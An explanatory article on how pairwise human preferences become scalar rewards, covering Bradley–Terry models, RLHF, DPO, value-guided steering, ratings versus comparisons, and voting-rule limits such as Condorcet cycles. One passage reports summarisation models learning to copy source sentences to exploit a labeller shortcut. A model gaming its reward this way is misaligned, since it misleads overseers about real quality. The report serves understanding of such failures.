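# Pairwise human preferences and scalar rewards: how each shapes the value functions that steer language models

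## What are preferences, rewards and value functions for a language model?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the prompt and the text so far, and the software samples one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model trained only on internet text produces plausible continuations, which are often not the answers a user wants. Developers therefore align the model by adjusting what it writes towards what people want, usually using people's judgments of its responses.

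Those data are mostly pairwise preferences, which are judgements that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Most alignment methods convert these judgements into a scalar reward, a single number for how good a finished response is. Methods that intervene while the model is still writing also need a value function, which predicts from an unfinished response how good the finished one will be.

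### From a choice to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of the field, gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response proposes an apology, a reasonable explanation and a new deadline. The other begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." A labeller picks the polite one. The record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but no measure of how much better the chosen response was.

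Developers collect thousands of such records, partly because people often find it easier to compare answers than to write a good one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. They then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave six pairs and a ranking of nine gave 36.

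Labellers do not always agree (in that project two of them made the same choice about 73% of the time), so a model of their choices has to predict a probability. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, or reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the polite email has a score of 1.6 and the curt one 0.5. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 1/1.33 ≈ 0.75, so the model predicts that people will choose the polite email about 75% of the time. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and about 90% when the polite email scores 2.2 higher.

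We can derive this formula by assuming that each person perceives each response's true score plus some random noise, and picks whichever response comes out higher. Zeng and colleagues show that if the noise follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logistic curve. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to both emails' scores changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by their own labellers averaged zero. Doubling the scores, however, would change the predicted 75% to 90%.

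Nobody observes the scores themselves. Developers estimate them with a reward model, typically a language model whose last layer they replace with one that outputs a single number. They train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response))

If the reward model scores the polite email 1.1 higher than the curt one, the loss on that pair is 0.29. If it scores the curt email 1.1 higher, the loss is 1.39, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The trained model estimates the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues state that theirs mostly reflects the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not any broader notion of human values.

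### High reward without too much drift

Given a reward model, the obvious plan would be to train the language model to write whatever gets the highest score. The trouble is that the reward model is only accurate on the sort of text it has seen. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, name two reasons for holding the language model close to its starting point: to keep it where the reward model can still be trusted, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses. The standard goal therefore subtracts a penalty. Over all possible models π, it is to maximise

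E[r(x, y)] − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y a response that π writes, and π_ref the reference model, meaning the language model before alignment. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over responses that π writes, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they part. The number η sets the price of drifting. (Many papers write β for it.)

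This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/η) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses to the prompt. To see why the solution holds, we can take its logarithm, solve for r, and substitute the result into the goal. For any one prompt, the goal becomes η log Z(x) − η · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best choice.

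To see the effect of η in the example of the student's email, suppose the reference model writes only the two responses above, the polite one 20% of the time and the curt one 80%. With η = 1, the score difference of 1.1 multiplies the odds of the polite email by three, which raises its share to 43%. With η = 0.5, the factor is about nine and the share rises to 69%. With η = 0.1, the curt email almost never appears. A response that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward, because the formula only reweights responses that the reference model can produce.

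No one can compute Z(x) for real responses because it sums over every possible text. Practical methods differ largely in how they avoid computing this sum.

### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model that is separate from the language model. For InstructGPT, developers first fine-tuned the language model on human-written answers, then fit a reward model to the comparisons. The language model then answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and developers adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update, and a penalty at every token to discourage drift from the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter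 GPT-3.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same records and dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the model:

r(x, y) = η log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + η log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference of two rewards, and in the difference that term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the language model itself:

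loss = −log σ(η log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − η log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. At the start of training π equals π_ref and the implied preference is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the polite email and halves that of the curt one, then with η = 1 the implied preference rises to 80%. The language model has become its own reward model, and training needs no fresh responses along the way.

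The two methods share a goal in theory, but they can produce different models. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two 50% each and never writes the third, and in the only comparison, the first beats the second. RLHF moves all the probability to the first response. DPO's loss is just as low for a model that avoids the second response and often writes the third, which no one has judged. They also reproduce a test on dialogue data in which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the PPO model's output in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest ties. Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO as good as PPO-based RLHF or better on models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the ranking seems to depend on the setting, especially on how well the comparisons cover what the model might write.

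*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that DPO removes the separate reward model but still converts pairwise preferences into one number per response. That number is now implicit in the language model itself, so the disagreement matters less than it might appear to the question of what a single score loses.

### The reward of a response and the value of a prefix

A reward is assigned to a finished response. While the model is still writing, there is only a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the response so far, and a prefix has no reward yet. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a reinforcement learning problem in which each prefix is a state, each next token is an action, and the reward is zero at every step except the last.

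The value of a prefix is the average reward of the finished responses that a given model would produce by continuing from it. Suppose the answer to the student so far is "Dear Professor", and nine in ten of the model's continuations would lead to the polite email, which scores 1.6, while the rest would lead to a response that scores 0.5. The value of the prefix is then 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.49. After "Just say", the proportions might be reversed, giving a value of 0.61. The value depends on which model writes the rest, so the same prefix can have a higher value under a well-aligned model than under the reference model. Carleton and colleagues also subtract the expected drift penalty from their values, so that the values match the goal.

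With values in hand, the reweighting formula works one token at a time. The probability of each candidate token becomes proportional to

π_ref(token | prefix) · exp(value of the prefix with that token added / η)

If the reference model were equally likely to open with "Dear Professor" or "Just say" (treating each as one token), the values above with η = 0.5 would raise the probability of "Dear Professor" from 50% to about 85%. The rule is exact only when the values are those of the optimally aligned model and include the penalty. In practice, a network has to learn to predict the values from finished, scored responses, so the quality of the steering depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

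### Training and steering

RLHF and DPO train a language model by permanently changing its weights, while steering changes what the model writes at the time of use and leaves the weights alone. Both training and steering can use value functions. PPO uses one during training to work out which tokens contributed to a good score, and Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from a copy of the reward model. In steering, the value function is used while the model answers users. It has to be trained separately, but it is usually far smaller than the language model.

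Carleton and colleagues steer by reweighting the most likely next tokens, as in the formula above. Another family of methods, called representation editing, changes the model's hidden states during generation. These are the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each token and uses to derive the next-token probabilities. The method that appears most often in this literature is RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues published in 2024. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) describes RE-Control as adding an adjustable vector to the hidden states and tuning it by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the vector in the direction that most increases the predicted value. To train the value function, Kong and colleagues collected hidden states, responses and rewards for 349,000 prompts.

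RE-Control's value function learns from the scores of individual responses, not directly from comparisons. Other editing methods do learn from comparisons. One listed in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) is BiPO, which learns a fixed direction for its edits from pairwise preferences.

### Two meanings of "multi-objective"

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, extend RE-Control with what they call a multi-objective value function. Their objectives are loss terms, which training tries to minimize. One moves the predictions towards the reward model's scores, another raises the value of the preferred response above that of the rejected one, and another keeps the value of the model's own response near that of the preferred response. They add these terms together to train a single value function with a single output, so "multi-loss value function" would be a clearer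 name.

Carleton and colleagues use the same word for a different problem, in which people want several conflicting things, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each objective m has its own reward R_m, and the user chooses non-negative weights λ_m that add up to one. The combined reward is the weighted sum Σ λ_m R_m. If one response scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each, then weights of 0.8 and 0.2 favour the first by 1.4 to 1.0, while equal weights favour the second by 1.0 to 0.5. Neither response is better on both objectives, so if these are the only options, both lie on the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Multi-objective alignment, in this sense, means letting the user choose a point on that front.

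The loss terms in Pref-CTRL apply only during the value function's training, so a user who wants a more cautious answer has no weight to adjust. Ashrafi and colleagues list alignment to several attributes as future work.

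## Why ask people to compare two responses instead of scoring one?

Most developers ask people to choose between responses and then estimate scores from the choices. The simplest method would be to have labellers rate each response, for example from 1 to 7, and train the reward model to predict the ratings, since it has to output a number. Developers use choices mainly because they expect people to choose more consistently than they rate. The evidence moderately supports this expectation, but a choice leaves out some information that a rating would record.

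### From paired comparisons to language models

Comparing items in pairs is a much older method than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to place items on a scale by asking people only which of two ranks higher. He assumed that a person's impression of each item varies with bell-shaped noise. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published what is now called the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the logistic curve instead. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

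In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on simulated robot tasks. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to teach neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, marked them as equal, or said that they could not compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, collected in less than an hour, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip.

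The researchers also tested comparisons without human inconsistency by replacing the human with a program that knew the true reward. The reward model learned either from each clip's exact score or from which of two clips scored higher. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards there varied widely in size and were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of data was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore make learning easier even when the scores are perfect, depending on the task.

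Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In early experiments, people asked for an absolute score struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Tests on synthetic tasks showed comparisons to be "almost as useful" as scores, so the team accepted slightly less information to get more consistent labels. Their labellers picked the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more responses.

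In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and defended comparisons over ratings in a footnote that cites recent work. Ouyang and colleagues then used the method for InstructGPT, and had labellers rank several responses at once to speed up collection. They suggested that labellers could instead edit responses or write critiques, and did not claim that comparisons were the best possible signal.

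### Why choices may be more consistent

The main argument for comparisons is that people score on different scales. Suppose a generous labeller would give the polite email to the professor a 6 and the curt one a 4, while a strict labeller would give them a 4 and a 2. If the generous labeller rates only the curt email and the strict one rates only the polite email, both emails get a 4, even though both labellers would choose the polite email if asked to compare the two.

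We can write a person's rating of a response as

rating = a + b · q + noise

where q is the quality of the response, a is the person's generosity, and b is how widely the person spreads the scores. When one person compares two responses, a cancels and the choice depends on b · (q₁ − q₂) plus noise. As long as b is positive, a difference in scale does not change which response the person tends to prefer. The same reasoning covers drift over time, since a labeller who becomes stricter over several months judges both responses in a pair by the stricter standard.

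People can use the same rating scale very differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting to rate paintings from 1 to 5. The average score ranged from 2.30 for the strictest specialist to 3.65 for the most generous. One specialist gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, while another did so in 81%. The specialists worked in three groups that rated different paintings, which may explain part of the spread. Still, all of them had reference paintings on screen to show what each score meant.

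Comparisons are still subject to some kinds of drift. If labellers gradually care more about brevity and less about accuracy, their choices will change too. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The share of labellers who preferred one source over the other stayed roughly constant.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert stresses that judging answers is easier than writing them. That supports scoring as much as comparing, so the case for comparisons depends on people being more consistent when they compare answers than when they score them.

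### What a choice leaves out

A comparison records which response a labeller prefers, but not by how much. A labeller who slightly prefers one email produces the same record as a labeller who finds the other email offensive. If many people judged the same pair, the share choosing each response would give some indication of how strong the preference was, but most pairs in the InstructGPT data had only one labeller.

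A choice also does not record whether either response is good. If both emails to the professor are rude, the labeller still picks the less rude one, and the record looks the same as it would for two excellent emails. Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem when they converted their specialists' comparisons into scores. Two standard conversion methods put the paintings in nearly the same order but gave them noticeably different scores. The scores matched closely only after the researchers fixed points on the scale using paintings whose ratings the specialists agreed on.

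A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, while a rating from 1 to 7 can carry up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. How useful the extra information is depends on how much of it is noise.

Comparisons can also take more time. Zhao and colleagues' specialists spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 hours on comparisons. A rating took about 34 seconds on average and a comparison about 42, but 50 paintings form 1,225 possible pairs, and each specialist judged 612 of them. The difference in time should be smaller for a reward model, which learns from a few responses to each of many prompts and does not need a complete ranking of a fixed set.

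### Do people agree more when they compare?

Zhao and colleagues tested the two methods directly by having the same specialists judge the same 150 paintings with both. Five specialists judged each of three categories of painting on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They first rated every painting, rested for two days, and then compared pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then ranked the paintings twice for each specialist, once from the ratings and once from the comparisons.

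| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the specialists' rankings (Kendall's W; 1 means identical rankings) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Rank correlation of individual specialists with their group | 0.78–0.92 | 0.71–0.87 |
| Correct ordering of paintings from high, medium and low quality tiers | 92% | 86% |
| Agreement on individual pairs, corrected for chance (Fleiss' κ; 1 means perfect agreement) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
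| Pairs on which all five specialists agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

The top three rows favour comparisons partly because the comparisons provided more data. Each painting appeared in about 24 of a specialist's comparisons but received only one rating per quality, so random errors had more chance to average out in the comparisons. The bottom two rows are a fairer test because the researchers converted each specialist's ratings into choices on the same pairs, treating equal ratings as ties. This also removes differences in how generously specialists rate, yet the comparisons still agreed more than the converted ratings did. Perhaps looking at two paintings side by side helps people see small differences, or perhaps a five-point scale is too coarse to record them.

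The gap is moderate, and it comes from a study of experts judging art. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them, which the researchers acknowledge may have helped.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked whether ratings and comparisons of language model responses lead to the same preferences. They had people rate responses by Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, from 1 to 7, and separately had people choose between the same responses or call them equal. The preference implied by the ratings matched the direct choice for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

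That figure overstates the conflict. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a preference. The two methods favored opposite responses in 14.2% of pairs. However, among pairs where both methods gave a preference, they disagreed about a third of the time, which is a lot given that random answers would disagree half the time. Ratings also produced more ties than direct choices, 40.8% against 30.9%, as we would expect if a seven-point scale hides small differences.

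Part of the conflict is ordinary noise. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choice matched the majority choice of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. The conflicting pairs also tended to contain responses of similar quality. People may also weigh different qualities when rating than when comparing. In one example, the people who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated them penalised it for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, so the direction of this effect is unclear. The study does not settle which method is more reliable, because the researchers measured agreement on ratings as an average distance (about one point) and agreement on choices as a percentage.

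How often people agree on comparisons depends heavily on the task and the instructions. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers more closely. Agreement then ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other first, they agreed about 95% of the time, so some of the disagreement probably came from oversights that discussion could correct.

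More labels per pair also help. Taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still usually bought one label per pair, to cover more pairs for the same money. Ouyang and colleagues did the same. They also divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four. These models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly less than the 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The labellers' tastes evidently overlapped, though one company had recruited them all for the same job.

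### Shared biases

Labellers can agree because they share a bias, so high agreement does not prove that their choices are good. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and labellers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were looking for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy, and that the models had learned to exploit this habit.

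Length can have a similar effect. The summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' trained models were longer than the human-written ones. After adjusting for length, people preferred the models' summaries about 5 percentage points less often, though they still chose the largest model's about 65% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between preferred and rejected responses, but they had capped responses at 128 tokens. Copying and length could also distort ratings, so these results do not show that comparisons are easier to bias than ratings.

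The order of two responses can affect which one a judge prefers, a problem specific to comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from that period, as a judge. They showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its preference changed with the order. The model had ties in 47.1% of pairs, compared with 30.9% for people. Some of the model's ties may have been genuine, so 47.1% is only an upper limit on how often the order decided the outcome. Checking both orders also doubles the number of queries. A comparison cost the researchers about 1.3 cents and a rating about 0.6 cents.

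Apart from the effect of order, the model agreed with the human majority almost as often as another person did (60.5% against 62.7%). Much stronger judge models are now available, so the exact figures are out of date. The precaution still makes sense because a judge comparing two responses always sees them in some order.

### Other kinds of feedback

Developers can recover some of the missing information by collecting graded preferences, in which labellers also indicate how strongly they prefer a response. Anthropic used an eight-point scale without a tie for early versions of its Claude models, while some public comparison sites let people answer "about the same". Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point scale of confidence and found that uncertain judgements helped the reward model less than confident ones but were still worth including. According to Lambert, most developers discard the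 grades before training and keep only the labeller's choice.

Ranking several responses gives more information for each prompt a labeller reads. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a full ranking carries up to log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, compared with 2 bits for picking the best of four. A ranking of nine produces 36 pairs but carries at most about 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from the others. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They solved the problem by processing all pairs from the same prompt together.

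Labellers can rate separate aspects of a response's quality. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers score summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and found that human feedback had improved coverage most. Ouyang and colleagues collected an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answers to 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response gave harmful advice. These ratings and answers can show that both responses in a pair were bad, or that the better-written one contained a false claim. They still depend on how each labeller applies the scale, although yes-or-no questions leave less room for differences.

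Unpaired approval is the simplest format. A user gives one response a thumbs up or thumbs down, as many chat products allow, without having to read a second. Developers can train on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). But a thumbs up, like a score, depends on how easily the user is satisfied, which is the problem comparisons avoid. Labellers can also mark particular words as good or bad, or write a critique. Lambert considers such feedback richer but harder to collect, and says developers do not use it extensively.

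For some tasks, a program can replace the labeller by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on code. The result can serve directly as a reward with a fixed meaning, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Programs can also create pairs by treating a correct solution as better than an incorrect one. To create pairs for instruction following, developers can request a description of the ocean with and without the instruction to use only lowercase letters, then prefer the response that obeys the instruction. Lambert reports that in such narrow domains these pairs can work better than judgements of general quality. These automatic checks cannot determine which of two explanations is clearer or which of two emails is more polite.

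### Where comparisons remain standard

Comparisons are still the usual choice for questions like these, which have no single correct answer. Lambert, whose lecture covers events up to 2026, says that almost everyone who trains on preferences uses pairs of chosen and rejected responses and keeps ratings as supplementary data. He also calls data collection the most opaque part of post-training, because few developers publish both their human preference data and how they collected it. His account is therefore more an informed description of the field than a count of what companies do.

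Some of these pairs are made from ratings. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, pairs highly rated responses with low-rated ones. A reward model trained on such pairs isn't given the ratings themselves, but inconsistencies in them can still affect which response is labeled better.

Comparisons are also common in evaluation. Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks models by users' choices between two responses, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses. Other fields still use ratings. Zhao and colleagues say the dominant way to judge the aesthetic quality of images is to average several people's ratings, though their own results favour comparisons for ranking images.

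## What can a single score capture of people's comparisons, and what does it miss?

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, one score per response captures everything we can learn from comparing those responses. If they do not, training still produces a score, but it is a kind of average that depends on which responses labellers compared. The score also hides disagreements between groups of people and cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

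### What comparisons reveal when the model holds

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, and labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. We therefore cannot conclude from the comparisons that a poem scored 3.0 is better than an email scored 1.6.

The amount a reward model adds to every score for a given prompt comes from its design and training, not from labellers' comparisons, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable even though one network produces them all. This doesn't change the exact solution for the best model, since adding 10 to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor. It matters more when comparing average rewards on two sets of prompts, or when training a value function to predict raw rewards across many prompts, because that function has to learn the arbitrary amounts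 too.

Differences between scores have a common unit, because a given difference predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response the same percentage of the time, whatever the prompt. But the unit measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If nearly everyone prefers an email that spells a professor's name correctly to one that misspells it, the difference in scores will be large even if they all consider the mistake minor.

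Some score differences between responses to the same prompt can also stay unknown. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other, the comparisons don't determine the gap in scores between the pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that learning is more efficient when the compared pairs link the responses well and the true differences between scores are large.

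Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, give another interpretation of the scores, as log probabilities. Suppose a labeller has an implicit probability distribution p* over responses, and chooses A over B with probability p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with r = log p*, so a perfectly trained reward model learns log p* up to a constant. They simulated about 33,000 choices from a distribution with two peaks, and a small network trained on those choices recovered both peaks. They also warn that the method can produce badly tuned models when labellers don't choose in the assumed way, for instance because they have diverse viewpoints.

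### What the fit recovers when the model is false

The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply across comparisons. If people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, they must prefer A to C by four to one, or 80% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds exactly when each response can be given a positive number so that the odds for every pair are the ratio of its two numbers.

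They also note that the Bradley–Terry model is automatically correct when one process generates the preferred responses and another independently generates the rejected ones. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first process is to produce it than the second. Developers can arrange this when they make synthetic pairs, as with the lowercase descriptions of the ocean, but not when people judge two responses from the same model.

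When people's choices don't fit any Bradley–Terry model, training finds the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues show that this is the model with the smallest average KL divergence between actual and predicted choices, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compare it.

Suppose labellers compare three emails to the professor. A opens with a joke, B is plain, and C is stiff. From best to worst, 60% of labellers rank them A, B, C, and the other 40%, who dislike the joke, rank them B, C, A. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

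| Comparison | People who choose the first email | Prediction from the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores put B first, although most people prefer A to B. If we differentiate the loss with respect to one email's score and set the result to zero, we find that the email's average predicted win rate against the others must equal its average actual win rate. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, while A averages 60% and C 20%. An email with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any given set of opponents, so the scores must rank the emails by these averages.

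In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) connect this result to the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks options by their average win rate. The rule comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The equivalence holds when there are unlimited comparisons and every response can have any score.

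Putting B first may be reasonable, since everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. The Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. Critics object that this rewards blandness, a complaint that may be fair for email openings but less serious for medical advice. Developers who fit Bradley–Terry scores to divided opinions have chosen a voting rule, usually without discussing it.

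Small changes in data preparation can change the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace several people's labels on a pair with the majority's answer. In the example, the data would record A as beating both other emails every time, so A would come first. This method follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Majority labels contain fewer accidental errors, but they leave out the 40% who dislike the joke.

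A response's average win rate also depends on which other responses are in the comparison set. If the language model had produced four nearly identical versions of B, more of each version's comparisons would be against the other versions, which it would beat only half the time. Its average win rate would drop to 58%, below A's 60%, and A would come first even though nobody's opinion had changed. Halpern and colleagues consider such near-duplicates especially likely with language models, which often write the same answer in many wordings. One proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone still has to define which responses count as similar.

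Real reward models also compute all scores from shared parameters, so the scores can't be set independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the score is a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can score one response below another even though everyone prefers it. This happens for some populations because the parameters that best fit the remaining comparisons get that pair wrong. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

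### Hidden groups of labellers

If half of the labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the people in the second. No method that uses only the percentage for each pair can distinguish the two populations.

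Pairwise percentages do limit how large each group of people with the same favourite can be. People whose favourite is A choose A in every comparison, so their share of the population cannot exceed A's lowest win rate. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such limits to work out which group sizes are possible. It then builds a model that writes each group's favourite response at a rate that reflects the group's possible size.

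Asking each person more than one question reveals more. If every labeller compares both A with B and B with C, nobody in the first population chooses B twice, while half of the second population does. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of types under fairly mild conditions. Raheja and Pochhi describe a similar result for rankings of three or more responses. The InstructGPT rankings contained such information, but the standard loss scores each pair separately and adds the results, which discards which answers came from the same person.

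Comparisons also don't show how strongly each group feels. Suppose each person has their own scores and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. In one population, everyone scores the first response 0.08 higher than the second. In another, 80% of people score the first response 0.6 higher, and 20% score it 4 lower. In both populations, about 52% of choices favour the first response. But in the second population, the average difference is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.32, so the second response is better if we care about average satisfaction. A reward model trained on either population would learn the same difference of 0.08 in favour of the first response.

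Halpern and colleagues show that this problem affects any choice model whose curve is not a straight line, even with unlimited data. They mention the time a labeller takes to answer as one possible clue to how strong a preference is.

Alignment can turn a small majority into a near-total one. If 51% of people prefer the first of two responses, the scores that best fit their choices differ by only 0.04. A model that starts out writing each response half of the time would write the first 51% of the time with a drift penalty of η = 1, but 98% of the time with η = 0.01. Kim and colleagues point out that without any drift penalty the model would write only the majority's choice, and that a shift of a few labellers could reverse the result.

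### A cycle that no score can represent

Now suppose three groups of equal size have these rankings:

- The first group ranks the responses A, B, C.
- The second group ranks them B, C, A.
- The third group ranks them C, A, B.

The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B by 2/3 to 1/3. B beats C by the same margin because the first and second groups prefer B, and C beats A because the second and third groups prefer C. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French philosopher who described it in 1785.

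No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Each response wins half of its comparisons on average, so the best-fitting scores are equal and predict 50% for every pair. Their loss is 0.693 per comparison, close to the 0.637 that a model would reach by predicting 2/3 for each majority, so the poor fit is hard to detect from the loss.

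Equal scores at least treat the groups evenly, but *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows that the scores stop being equal if labellers never compare one of the pairs. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the scores put A first. The fitted score difference is 0.693 for each compared pair, so the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when two-thirds actually prefer C. Leaving out the comparison of A with B would instead put B first, and leaving out B with C would put C first.

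### Vectors instead of scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each response by a list of numbers, or vector, in what they call the General Preference Model. In the simplest version a response has two numbers, v = (a, b), and the log-odds that people prefer response i to response j are

s(i preferred to j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

The probability is σ(s), as before. This product is antisymmetric: swapping the two responses changes its sign, so the two probabilities always add up to one. The order in which a judge would see the responses has no effect.

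The product equals the two vectors' lengths multiplied together, times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. To represent the cycle, we can place A at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, each with a squared length of 0.8. The angle from A to B is 120 degrees, so the log-odds are 0.8 × sin 120° ≈ 0.693, and σ(0.693) ≈ 2/3. The angles from B to C and from C back to A are also 120 degrees, so all three probabilities are correct.

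The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the second number is the same for every response. If v = (r, 1), the product becomes rᵢ − rⱼ, and the arrows end on a straight line, where no cycle is possible. With more pairs of numbers per response, the General Preference Model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among a finite set of responses. The network processes each response only once, so comparing every pair among 50 responses takes 50 runs, rather than the 1,225 needed by a model that reads two responses together.

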